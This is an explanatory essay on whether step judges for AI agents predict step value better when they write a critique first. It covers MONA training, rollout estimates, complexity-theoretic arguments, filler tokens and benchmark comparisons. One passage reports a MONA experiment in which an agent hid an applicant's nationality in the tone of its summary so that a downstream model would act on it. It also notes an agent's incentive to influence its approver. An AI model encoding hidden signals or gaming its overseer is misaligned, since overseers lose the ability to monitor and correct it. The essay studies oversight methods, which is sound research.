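# Do written critiques make judges of an agent's steps more accurate, or only easier to check?

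## What a step judge predicts and what a critique could add

A language model that works as an agent carries out a task in steps, such as running a command, reading the output or editing a file. Developers often can't tell whether the work has succeeded until the end. To get a verdict sooner, they use a second language model as a step judge, which predicts how much a given step helps the final outcome. Researchers call a model trained for this job a process reward model. Some step judges output only a number, while others first write a critique, a passage assessing the step, and then give the number.

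Writing a critique takes time and computation, but it could help in two ways. It might make the judge's prediction more accurate, or it might leave accuracy about the same but give people something to read, so that they can catch the judge's mistakes. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give both reasons in *STEPWISER*, where they describe a judge that reasons in writing about each step of a solution as "more transparent and potentially more accurate". Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

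Accuracy matters most when the prediction itself is the training signal, as in myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed in *MONA* (2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards that arrive late in a task also reinforce the early steps, so an agent can learn a multi-step scheme that earns reward in a way its designers never wanted. MONA instead gives each step its whole reward at once, by adding an overseer's approval to the step's immediate reward. The approval is a forecast of how much the step improves future prospects, made without seeing what happens next. Any incentive the agent has to plan ahead therefore comes from these forecasts, and if the overseer overrates some kind of step, training produces more of it.

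The forecasts don't have to be perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to them in a small grid world, the agent behaved as intended less consistently, but even with heavy noise they could find a setting that worked by letting the agent optimize over more than one step. A judge that always errs in the same direction is more worrying than one with random noise, because a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its approver. MONA also needs a judge that actually predicts, so the overseer can't simply let a frozen copy of a model finish the task and pass on the result as approval. In an experiment with loan applications, doing this brought back the unwanted behaviour, because the agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary and the frozen model picked it up.

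### Step value and the rollout estimate

A policy is the agent seen as a rule for choosing the next action. A trajectory is the sequence of actions it takes on one task, together with what it observes after each. The value of a step is the final reward to expect if the policy takes that step and then carries on, which Xi, Liao and colleagues, in *AgentPRM* (2025), write for agent tasks as

Q^π(s, a) = the expected final reward after action a in situation s, with policy π choosing every later action.

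When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this value is the probability of success. It depends on π, the agent assumed to take the remaining steps, so an overseer judging a step has to decide which agent to imagine. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between forecasting how the task would go if the overseer finished it and forecasting how it would go if the agent continued. They regard the first as safer but more restrictive, and used the second in their main experiments.

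Nobody can observe Q directly, so researchers usually estimate it from rollouts. They let the policy finish the task N times from the same point, count the K successes, and take K/N. If the true value is q, then K follows a binomial distribution and the estimate has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/N), which is large when there are few rollouts. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a judge trained to match K/N exactly may be fitting this noise.

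Judges are needed mainly because rollouts take a lot of compute and, for agents, are often unavailable. As Oh, Li and colleagues point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot go back and try again.

### A correct critique with a wrong score

Suppose an agent has to total a firm's March refunds from a folder of invoices in six currencies, and it could take either of two next steps. In step A, it copies out every refund and its currency correctly. From there it tends to continue by hand and make an arithmetic error, and it reaches the right total in 2 out of 10 rollouts. In step B, it writes a script to convert the currencies but misspells a column name. The script crashes, the agent reads the error message and corrects the spelling, and it reaches the right total in 8 out of 10 rollouts.

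The rollout estimates are 0.2 for step A and 0.8 for step B, each with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/10), or about 0.13. The 95% intervals, by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, run from 0.06 to 0.51 for step A and from 0.49 to 0.94 for step B. The gap of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.18, so the ranking of the two steps is fairly reliable, but each estimate is rough. Reducing each estimate's standard error to 0.04 would take 100 rollouts per step.

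Suppose a judge examines step B and correctly writes that the script refers to a column that does not exist and will fail when it runs. If the judge then scores the step at 0.1, the score is 0.7 too low, because the critique covers only the step and the value depends on what this agent does afterwards. For the critique to help predict the value, the judge would also have to note that the crash produces a clear error message and that this agent usually repairs such slips. For step A, it would have to note that the agent is bad at long sums.

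Step correctness, meaning whether a step contains an error, is thus a different target from step value. Xi and colleagues argue that agent tasks often lack a clear-cut notion of correctness. For example, an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can press "back". Correctness is clearer in mathematics, but it still doesn't always match value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that models reach right answers from wrong steps and wrong answers from right ones. They count this as a fault in rollout labels, as does *SCAN* (2025), which objects that such labels measure the completing model's potential and not the step's correctness. That objection is fair when the goal is to find errors, but the completing model's potential is the right thing to measure when forecasting outcomes, provided that model is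 the agent being judged.

In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, how much the choice of training labels mattered depended on the test. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by rollouts and once by asking a large language model to check each step, and trained a judge on each set. On finding the first wrong step, the judge trained on the model's checks did better, with an average score of 46.5 out of 100 against 40.1. On picking the best of eight solutions, the judge trained on rollouts did slightly better, with 65.9% correct against 65.3%. That gap is too small to show that rollouts are better, but the judge trained on the model's checks clearly did not repeat its large advantage on the second test.

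Many step judges never learn to distinguish 2 successful rollouts in 10 from 8 in 10. A common labelling rule marks a step as good if any rollout from it succeeds, so steps A and B would both pass. Zhang and colleagues recommend this rule for anyone who must use rollouts to detect errors. A judge trained this way may be useful, but its score does not estimate step value, even if it writes a critique first.

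The value also changes with the agent while the critique of the step can stay the same. A model with reliable arithmetic might finish from step A nine times in ten. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a judge's error accordingly:

score − value for the agent in use = (score − value for the training agent) + (value for the training agent − value for the agent in use).

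Better training can shrink the term in the first bracket but not the one in the second, and developers often take their training rollouts from a stronger model than the one they later judge. Qiao and colleagues compared a judge's scores with the success rates of a small, weak model and found that the scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) had already found that leading step judges overestimate success. They thought this unsurprising because the judges aren't told which model will finish the work.

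### Judges that score directly and judges that write first

A direct scorer reads the task and the steps so far and outputs a score in one pass. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) writes this score as r = σ(f(x, s)), where x is the task, s is the steps up to and including the one being judged, f is the network's raw output, and σ is a function that maps that output to a number between 0 and 1. Developers typically build such a judge by replacing the layer of a language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Xiong and colleagues put models that output only a "+" or "−" in the same class, because no reasoning comes before the verdict.

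A critique-first judge samples a critique z from p(z | x, s), then computes a score r = h(x, s, z). Often h is the probability the model assigns to "yes" rather than "no" after writing the critique, but other judges write a number instead. Critique-out-loud reward models have the same structure but critique and score a whole answer.

In that formula, z is a random draw, so a second critique of the same step can lead to a different score, and a developer can sample several critiques and average the scores. Because h takes in x and s as well as z, the judge still has access to the step when it scores, and the design does not force the score to depend on the critique. Only experiments can settle whether the critique is faithful, meaning that it states what in fact produced the score.

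Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, but someone using one as a judge may not see that text. Anthropic tells developers that they see only a summary of Claude's thinking, never the raw chain of thought, and that a setting can omit even the summary. Such a judge can write at length but return only a number, so it looks like a judge that scores directly. Asking it for "only a score" removes the visible critique, but the model may still write out its reasoning before it scores.

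### Measures of accuracy

Researchers use four main measures, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another. The table applies three of them to invented judges of two steps, A and B, whose true values are 0.2 and 0.8. The last column shows which step each judge would select.

| Judge | Score for A | Score for B | Mean squared error | Calibration error | Step selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
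| Close on both | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | B |
| Same score for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | Toss-up |
| Right order, too generous | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | B |
| Marks correctness only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.70 | A |

Squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the step's value. Experimenters can only estimate that value from rollouts, and noise in the estimates inflates the error. Even a judge that gave the true value q would have an expected error of q(1 − q)/N with N rollouts. For steps like A and B, this is 0.016 with ten rollouts and 0.16 with one, so errors from studies that used different numbers of rollouts are not directly comparable.

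Ranking accuracy is how often the judge puts the better candidate first. It ignores the size of the scores, so the over-generous judge still gets a perfect result. A judge is well calibrated if its scores match actual success rates, so that about 70% of the steps it scores near 0.7 end in success. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between mean score and success rate in each. Park and colleagues caution that a judge can reduce this error to zero by returning the dataset's average success rate every time, as the second judge in the table does.

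Best-of-N measures usefulness more directly. It samples N answers, keeps the one the judge scores highest, and measures how often that answer is right. But it can make a judge look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that several published judges gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. Those judges seem to have been scoring the final answer more than the steps leading to it.

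The right measure depends on the use. A MONA agent learns to take whichever step scores highest, so the ranking of candidate steps in the same situation matters a great deal. The scale matters too, because the approval is added to an immediate reward, and an inflated forecast can outweigh that reward.

None of these measures captures legibility, which is how well a reader can use the judge's text to tell a right score from a wrong one. A supervisor who sees only the score of 0.1 for step B can't tell whether it is right. If the critique adds that the script will crash on a misspelled column, a supervisor who knows the agent fixes such errors can see why the score is too low. The critique is then useful even though it hasn't improved the prediction. It could also do harm if fluent text makes people trust a wrong score that they would otherwise have checked. Testing for these effects requires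 human readers, as in OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code for reviewers.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

An experimenter can credit written critiques with a gain in accuracy only by comparing two judges that differ in the writing and little else. Such a comparison is hard to arrange. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares direct and critique-first judges with unusual care, but the judges still differ in several other ways.

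- The base model should be the same, since a newer or larger model may judge better in any format. Shan and colleagues do match this.
- The labels should measure the same thing for the same policy. A judge trained on step correctness starts at a disadvantage if the test is future success.
- Training data and training method should match. The critique-first judge of Shan and colleagues first imitated reasoning written by GPT-5 and then learned by reinforcement, while their direct scorer learned by fitting outcomes.
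- Computation should match, or the experimenter should at least report it. That critique-first judge writes about 300 tokens (word fragments) for every segment of about 120 that it assesses. A direct scorer writes none, and might improve too if its developers spent the same budget on it.
- The number of samples should match. An average over eight critiques is less noisy than one pass of a direct scorer, and the fair opponent for it may be an average over several direct scorers.
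- Both judges should have the same information about the policy. Shan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that included the agent's size and average success rate and asked it to infer the agent's abilities from the partial solution. Its mean squared error was 0.129, against 0.164 without those additions. If only the critique-first judge gets such a prompt, the writing will take the credit for what the prompt did.

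## Theory: why writing first could improve a prediction

A critique that a judge writes from its input alone contains no new evidence about how the task will end. Let y be the outcome, and keep x for the task, s for the steps so far and z for the critique. The judge produces z from x, s and the random numbers it uses for sampling, and those random numbers have nothing to do with what the agent does later. Someone who already has x and s therefore learns nothing more about y from z:

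I(y; z | x, s) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in this case given x and s. It follows that P(y = 1 | x, s, z) = P(y = 1 | x, s). An ideal predictor with unlimited computation would output that probability with or without a critique, so writing one would not improve its prediction.

Real judges are not ideal. Most people need paper to work out 4,817 × 3,962, even though the digits determine the answer. Writing a critique could help a judge in the same way, by giving it more computation or by helping it use what it has already learned.

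Judges that run tools are an exception. In the refund example, a judge that opens the invoice folder and runs the script gets information that was not in its input, and its critique can include findings that help predict the outcome. Any resulting gain in accuracy comes from the tool, so a fair comparison would give the direct scorer the same tool output.

### What one pass can compute

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, sends its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at the same time, using results from the layer before. A longer input therefore adds operations in parallel but none in sequence.

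Theorists describe this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The argument about judges needs three definitions. The first two follow *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

- TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length n, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n, but the depth may not grow at all.
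- P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. It contains everything in TC⁰.
- A P-complete problem is one of the hardest in P. A very simple procedure converts any other problem in P into it, so constant-depth circuits that solved it could solve everything in P.

The argument starts from a result about transformers that answer in one pass. If the numbers inside the model have about log n bits each, enough to record a position in a text of n tokens, then circuits in TC⁰ can reproduce whatever the model computes. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small, constant-depth circuit, using majority gates for the averaging that combines information from different positions. The number of layers is constant, so the whole circuit also has constant depth.

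Some value functions appear to exceed that limit. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructed tasks in which constant-depth circuits can compute both the rules and the best policy, but computing the value is P-complete. They built some of these tasks from the circuit value problem, which is to determine what a given circuit outputs on a given input.

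A policy can be easy to follow even when its value is hard to compute. Suppose an agent evaluates a circuit one gate at a time and earns a reward of 1 if the last gate outputs 1. Choosing a move is easy, since any gate with known inputs will do, but forecasting the reward before the first move requires working out the whole circuit. Even a rough forecast is hard, because the value is either 0 or 1. Feng and Zhong's result concerns the value of the best policy, but an agent could follow that policy in these tasks, so the result applies to step value too.

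Writing removes the limit on sequential work, because each token the model writes becomes input for its next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that transformers that write polynomially many tokens before answering can solve exactly the problems in P. In their proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape reading and writing symbols. Each token records one step of the machine. The transformer adds up the machine's past moves to find its current position on the tape, then looks up the last symbol written there. The proof assumes idealised attention and small changes to the standard transformer design.

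Shan and colleagues combine these results to argue for judges that write a critique before scoring. Computing a value function may take more sequential computation than a direct scorer can do in one pass, and written reasoning can provide the extra computation.

### How far the complexity argument reaches

These are worst-case results about inputs of unlimited length. They imply that, if TC⁰ is smaller than P, no fixed-depth transformer could score every position in Feng and Zhong's tasks correctly at all input lengths. They don't give the average error on software tasks or mathematics problems of ordinary length, and nobody has shown that the values in such tasks are P-complete. Shan and colleagues also infer that making a direct scorer larger should help only a little, since a transformer of any practical size stays within TC⁰. That doesn't strictly follow, because larger models usually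 have more layers, and a few more can be enough to solve problems of a given length.

The argument also assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which theorists widely believe but nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026. Recent results have refuted one belief of this kind and confirmed another. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of a basic logic problem that, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), implied many other hardness results. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that a month later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. Neither result settles whether TC⁰ equals P.

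One version of the argument does not rely on the unproved assumption. If the numbers inside the model have a fixed number of bits, whatever the input length, a single pass stays within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. Theorists have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than P. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that these models can solve every problem in P if they write polynomially many tokens.

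The length of real critiques is a bigger problem for step judges. For a 10,000-token input, a logarithmic number of written tokens is about 13, a linear number is on the order of 10,000, and a quadratic number is on the order of 100 million. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where a logarithmic number helps, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that models limited to a logarithmic number stay within TC⁰. A linear number lets a model simulate machines that read their input once and keep a fixed amount of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a quadratic number to decide whether a path connects two points in a network.

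If critiques stay at about 300 tokens, as in Shan and colleagues' experiments, while trajectories grow, the judge remains within TC⁰ and the theorem gives no reason to expect a gain. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their argument needs polynomially long reasoning and that practical limits keep reasoning short. The theory suggests looking for gains in tasks where the forecast depends on many steps that each build on the last, using critiques long enough to follow those steps.

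### Using what the model has already learned

A short critique may still help a judge combine facts it has learned separately. In the refund example, the judge may have learned that a misspelled column name crashes a script and that this agent usually repairs such crashes, but still fail to combine the two facts in one pass.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a failure like this in DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model. They asked it questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, without letting it reason in words. When they decoded its internal states on questions it got wrong, they found the two atomic numbers but not the sum. If the model had written the two numbers down first, it would have had only the addition left to do.

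Shan and colleagues add that a critique-first judge can draw on its earlier training more directly because it keeps the layer that predicts words, whereas a direct scorer has a new output layer that must be trained from scratch. Any gain from this comes from the form of the output, so it could appear even if the critique added little computation.

### Whether the text has to be readable

The proof about P doesn't require text that a person can follow. The tokens only have to carry results from one pass to the next, so a private code would work as well as English. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model learned to store its intermediate results in latent tokens, which hold internal states rather than words. A judge could in principle gain all the accuracy that reasoning offers without producing anything a supervisor could read.

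Researchers have also replaced written reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) sampled 100 chains of thought for each question and tried strings of dots up to the length of the longest one. According to Brauer and colleagues, the dots gave no benefit. Pfau and Merrill (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers can use dots to solve two hard algorithmic tasks that they can't solve when they answer immediately, but the models learned to do this only with specific, detailed supervision.

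More recent large models benefit without such training. Brauer and colleagues put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% correct to 61%, and Kimi K2, another open-weight model, rose from 18% to 36%. Gains on other tasks were smaller. On sums of two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3 rose only from 21% to 24%, and a third model, Qwen 3 480B, did not improve on addition. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which suggests that the models use the extra positions to work on a question they have already read.

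To check this, Brauer and colleagues took the model's internal states at the dots from its run on one system of equations and copied them into its run on another. The answer changed in about 35% of cases, but it became the answer to the first system in only about 6%. So the states at the dots affect the answer, even though the dots mean nothing.

Written reasoning adds a different kind of computation from filler such as dots. Written words can carry a result back to the first layer, so the next pass can build on it. Dots can't do this because they are the same whatever the model has worked out. They only lengthen the input, and a transformer that reads polynomially many dots in one pass is still within TC⁰. Brauer and colleagues saw a matching difference inside DeepSeek V3. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as in an ordinary single pass, but spread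 over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

A critique could therefore make a score more accurate even if its content played no part. An experimenter can test this by giving a direct scorer as many filler tokens as the critique has words. If the two judges do equally well, the extra positions explain the gain. If the critique helps because the judge uses results written in it, editing those results should change the score. Brauer and colleagues' tasks have short, definite answers and none involves judging an agent's step, so their figures don't show how much filler would help a step judge.

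### Averaging several critiques

Sampling a critique also adds a source of error that a direct scorer doesn't have. Let q be the step's true value. Suppose the scores that follow different critiques of this step have mean μ and variance σ², and let r̄ be the average of K of them. Its error splits into two parts:

r̄ − q = (r̄ − μ) + (μ − q)

Square both sides and take the expectation over the sampled critiques. The cross term disappears because r̄ equals μ on average. The judge samples each critique independently, so the variance of r̄ is σ²/K, which gives

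expected squared error = (μ − q)² + σ²/K = bias² + variance/K.

Suppose a step has a true value of 0.5. Half of a judge's critiques stress that the agent can recover and lead to a score of 0.8, and the other half stress that it may not recover and lead to a score of 0.2. The mean score is 0.5, so the judge is unbiased, and the variance is 0.3² = 0.09. A direct scorer that always outputs 0.4 has a bias of −0.1 and a squared error of 0.01. The table adds a third judge whose critiques lead to scores 0.2 higher than the first judge's, at 1.0 and 0.4.

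| Critiques averaged | Scores of 0.8 or 0.2 | Scores of 1.0 or 0.4 | Direct score of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.0409 | 0.01 |

With one critique, the unbiased judge's error is nine times the direct scorer's. The two errors are equal when the judge averages nine critiques, which takes 2,700 tokens per step at 300 tokens each. The generous judge's error never falls to the direct scorer's level, because averaging removes the scatter but not the bias that all its critiques share. If every critique is based on the assumption that a crash is fatal, the average score from a hundred critiques will still be too low.

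Training can reduce scatter as well. Shan and colleagues reward each critique with 1 − (y − r)², where y is the outcome of one run and r is the score. Because the critique has no information about the run beyond the input, the expected penalty is

q(1 − q) + bias² + variance.

The first term is the randomness in the outcome, which the judge can't change. The other two terms fall as the judge improves, so this training pushes different critiques of a step towards the same score. A judge trained well in this way has less to gain from averaging scores across critiques than one that only follows a prompt.

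Averaging also can't replace longer reasoning. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues in its subtitle that a long chain of thought "can be worth exponentially many short ones". If ten critiques each stop after the first few steps of a calculation, averaging them won't finish it, because none of them can build on the others.

### What reasoning cannot supply

Step value is an average over chance, both in the agent's choices and in its environment. A judge that knows the odds can still forecast accurately by reporting them. But the judge can't work out the odds by reasoning if they are neither in the input nor in what it has learned. If the agent in the refund example relies on a currency service that fails one day in five, the judge needs some record of those failures. Even with the right odds, it can't tell whether the service will fail today.

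The agent's abilities pose the same problem. Suppose half of the agents that might be working on the refunds would recover from the crash and succeed 9 times in 10, while the other half would succeed once in 10. A judge that can't tell which kind it is watching minimizes its expected squared error by answering 0.5. That answer is 0.4 away from either kind of agent's true chance of success, which gives a squared error of 0.16, and writing more doesn't reduce it.

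Earlier steps may contain evidence of the agent's ability, for example if it has already repaired a similar crash, and careful reasoning can make better use of that evidence. Otherwise the information has to come from outside the critique. Judges can get it from training on the agent's own outcomes, whether or not they write a critique first, or from a description of the agent in the prompt. Shan and colleagues update their description with a running average of the agent's rewards as the agent improves during training.

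## Experiments scored against measured future value

Written reasoning can improve a forecast in theory, but only experiments can show whether it does at practical lengths. Shan and colleagues compared both kinds of judge against rollout estimates on mathematics problems. Most comparable experiments on agents use a stand-in for a step's value, such as the share of the task already done. Studies of language models forecasting world events add some indirect evidence.

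### Judges fitted to one fixed policy

Shan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, as the policy and froze it so that its values would not change. They then trained direct scorers and critique-first judges to predict the policy's success, starting from five sizes of Qwen3 base model, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated each set-up with ten random seeds. Both kinds of judge learned from the outcomes of the policy's own attempts. The direct scorers minimized squared error and the critique-first judges maximized a reward of 1 minus the squared error, so their objectives were nearly the same. Each critique-first judge reasoned first and then gave a whole number from 0 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1.

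To test the judges, Shan and colleagues cut the policy's solutions to 1,024 problems into 14,190 partial solutions and had the policy complete each one 16 times. The critique-first judges had a lower mean squared error than the direct scorers at every model size. Their error fell as the models grew and varied little between seeds. The direct scorers did about as badly at 14 billion parameters as at 0.6 billion, and their results varied sharply between seeds. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the direct scorers' results, because the team tried five learning rates and two training lengths for them but used a single setting for all the critique-first judges.

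The advantage was larger on problems unlike those in training:

| Test problems | Direct scorer's error | Critique-first judge's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, the source of the training problems | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500, easier problems | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024, harder competition problems | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

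With 16 rollouts per label, noise adds at most 0.25/16, or about 0.016, to each judge's error on the DeepScaleR problems. Because it adds the same amount for both judges, it doesn't change the difference between them, but it makes the percentage reduction somewhat too small. Subtracting the full 0.016 would raise the reduction from 20% to about 26%. Both judges have low errors on AIME, probably because the policy rarely solves these problems and a judge can do well by scoring nearly everything low. The absolute gap between the judges is widest on MATH-500.

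An agent in training chooses between alternatives, so Shan and colleagues also tested ranking. They generated eight possible next segments for each of 1,024 problems, estimated each segment's value from 32 rollouts, and counted how often the judge's top-ranked segment had the highest estimated value.

| Candidates | Guessing | Direct scorer | Critique-first judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
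| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

The critique-first judge leads by 10 to 13 percentage points. Each gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so the choice of problems doesn't explain it. Still, with eight candidates, the critique-first judge picks the best one only a third of the time. Some of those misses come from noise in the labels. A value estimated from 32 rollouts can have a standard error of almost 0.09, enough to swap the order of two candidates of similar value, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with the label.

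### What else could explain the gap

The full critique-first judge predicts better than the direct scorer, but the two differ in more than whether they write a critique. Shan and colleagues' other comparisons, shown in the table, help to separate the causes. All the rows concern the same policy. Small differences between rows may not mean much, since the full critique-first judge scores 0.051 in one comparison and 0.053 in another.

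| Judge | Writes first | Learned from this policy's outcomes | Has a description of the policy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | Yes | No | Yes | 0.299 |
| GPT-5, prompted | Yes | No | No | 0.164 |
| GPT-5, prompted | Yes | No | Yes | 0.129 |
| Direct scorer | No | Yes | No | 0.067 |
| Critique-first judge | Yes | Yes | No | 0.058 |
| Critique-first judge that never imitated GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.056 |
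| Critique-first judge, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.051 |

Writing out its reasoning is not enough to make a judge accurate. A judge that always answers 0.5 can't have a squared error above 0.25, so the prompted Qwen3 model, at 0.299, does worse than that. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, but its error is still about twice that of the direct scorer. Training on the policy's own outcomes helps most. That alone cuts the Qwen3 model's error from 0.299 to 0.056, a drop about 18 times as large as the gap between the two trained judges.

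The advantage does not come mainly from imitating GPT-5. Skipping that stage raises the judge's error only from 0.051 to 0.056, which is still below the direct scorer's. The imitation mainly kept the critiques at a steady length.

The description of the policy explains a larger share of the difference. Without it, the error rises to 0.058, a little under half of the way to the direct scorer's 0.067. It is surprising that the description helps at all, because the policy was fixed. Every prompt therefore gave the same policy size and average success rate, which can't distinguish one step from another. The gain may come instead from the accompanying instruction to work out the policy's abilities from the partial solution.

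That leaves a gap of about 0.009 between two judges that learned from the policy's outcomes without a description of the policy. The judges still differ in their output layers and training methods. The direct scorer also learns a value at every token, while the critique-first judge scores only at the boundaries between segments. By Shan and colleagues' formulas, the critique-first judge's initial training takes about 2.4 times as much computation.

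Training one more judge would separate the effect of the writing from most of these differences. It would use the same Qwen3 model, prompt and reward, but give its score from 0 to 10 without writing out any reasoning first. Shan and colleagues did not train such a judge in the main experiments or the appendices. Their ablations remove the imitation stage and the policy description, but never the reasoning.

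Making the direct scorer 23 times larger didn't help, as Shan and colleagues had predicted from the limits on what one pass can compute. The variation between seeds fits that explanation less well. If a network of a given size could not represent the value function, every seed should fail by a similar amount. Some seeds did much better than others, so at least part of the problem is in training, plausibly because the new output layer has to learn from scratch. Keeping the original output layer might then fix some of the problem without any critique, though the evidence for this is indirect.

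### From better forecasts to a better policy

Shan and colleagues then used each judge to train the policy, reinforcing a segment to the extent that the final result exceeded the judge's forecast. After 200 rounds, the policy trained with the direct scorer answered 50.39% of questions correctly, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, and the one trained with the critique-first judge answered 51.90%. Two methods without a judge reached 50.22% and 49.93%.

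This gain of 1.5 points is less certain than the gain in prediction. Two further runs with the direct scorer reached 51.23% and 50.93%, bringing its mean to 50.85%. Shan and colleagues report only one run with the critique-first judge. If that run came from the same distribution as the other three, a t-test puts the chance of a difference this large at about one in six. Nearly nine tenths of the original gain also comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems, and the two policies are level on MATH-500.

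Shan and colleagues subtract the forecast from a real outcome, so a bad forecast adds noise but does not change the policy's average reward. Even if the effect here is small, accuracy could still matter a lot in MONA, where the forecast is itself part of the reward.

Training with the critique-first judge takes about 2.1 times as much computation per round as training with the direct scorer. Estimating the values with four rollouts per segment, the method the critiques replace, would take 4.3 times as much as the direct scorer. Using longer segments, so that a long response gets 10 scores instead of 33, would lower the critique-first figure to about 1.3 times. Shan and colleagues calculated this saving but did not test how longer segments affect accuracy.

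### Telling the judge about the policy

Shan and colleagues' prompt describes the agent in words, but an experimenter can also give the judge a record of what the agent has done. A direct scorer can use that record too.

*V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct scorer that works this way. Before a language model starts a problem, the scorer predicts whether the model will solve it, based on that problem and a list of earlier problems, each marked with whether the model solved it. One network turns the problems into vectors, and a second, designed for predictions from tables, outputs a probability in a single pass. When the language model changes, only the list has to change.

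They compared V₀ with an ordinary value model, a direct scorer that has to keep training as the policy changes, on three policies during training. V₀'s squared calibration error was 0.072 against the value model's 0.113 for the first policy, 0.099 against 0.140 for another, and 0.098 for both judges on the remaining one. The difference in ranking was larger early in training. During the first pass through the data, V₀ scored a solved problem above an unsolved one 88% to 89% of the time, and the value model did so 64% to 73% of the time. The two judges differ in design as well as inputs, so the record may not account for all of the improvement. V₀ also judges only whole tasks at the start, not single steps.

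They point out that any judge with information about the policy can reduce its error just by learning which policies are strong, without using any information about the problem. Its predictions would be fairly accurate on average but useless for choosing between two steps by the same agent, because both would get the same score. To prevent this, they train the judge to rank pairs of problems for a single policy, so that a general bonus for strong policies cancels out.

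For agents in the middle of a task, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, use past runs of the same task. Their direct scorer, Precog-RM, turns each of the agent's actions and each response from the environment into a vector, and a two-layer transformer combines these into one vector for the whole run. It does the same for a handful of finished runs whose outcomes are known. Let d₁ be the distance from the current run to the average successful run and d₀ the distance to the average failed run. Then

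predicted chance of success = exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₀)).

On tasks outside its training data, Precog-RM ranked successful runs above failed ones 93% to 95% of the time in a customer-service benchmark and 78% to 87% of the time in simulated medical consultations. These figures are for complete runs. To test unfinished runs, Gill and colleagues let Precog-RM stop a run once its confidence in the outcome reached at least 90%. It stopped 45% of the customer-service runs early and predicted the outcome correctly in about 84% of those, so it was somewhat overconfident. On a benchmark of function calls, it stopped 37% of runs and was correct in about 90% of those. Its early predictions in the medical consultations were close to chance, although it stopped fewer runs there.

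The scorer worked fairly well on agents it had not been trained on. When Gill and colleagues trained it on runs by one model and tested it on runs by another, it ranked pairs correctly about 80% of the time. Adding runs by a second model to the training data raised this to about 84%, close to the 86% it reached when the training data included runs by the model being tested.

They also used the forecasts as rewards, which is closer to MONA than Shan and colleagues' training is. When the scorer was confident enough, they ended the run and used the predicted outcome as the reward instead of the real one. One confidence threshold saved 47% of the computation, and the trained agent succeeded on 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% when trained only on real outcomes and 20.8% before training. A lower threshold saved 63%, but success fell to 28.3%, which is only about half the improvement from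 training on real outcomes.

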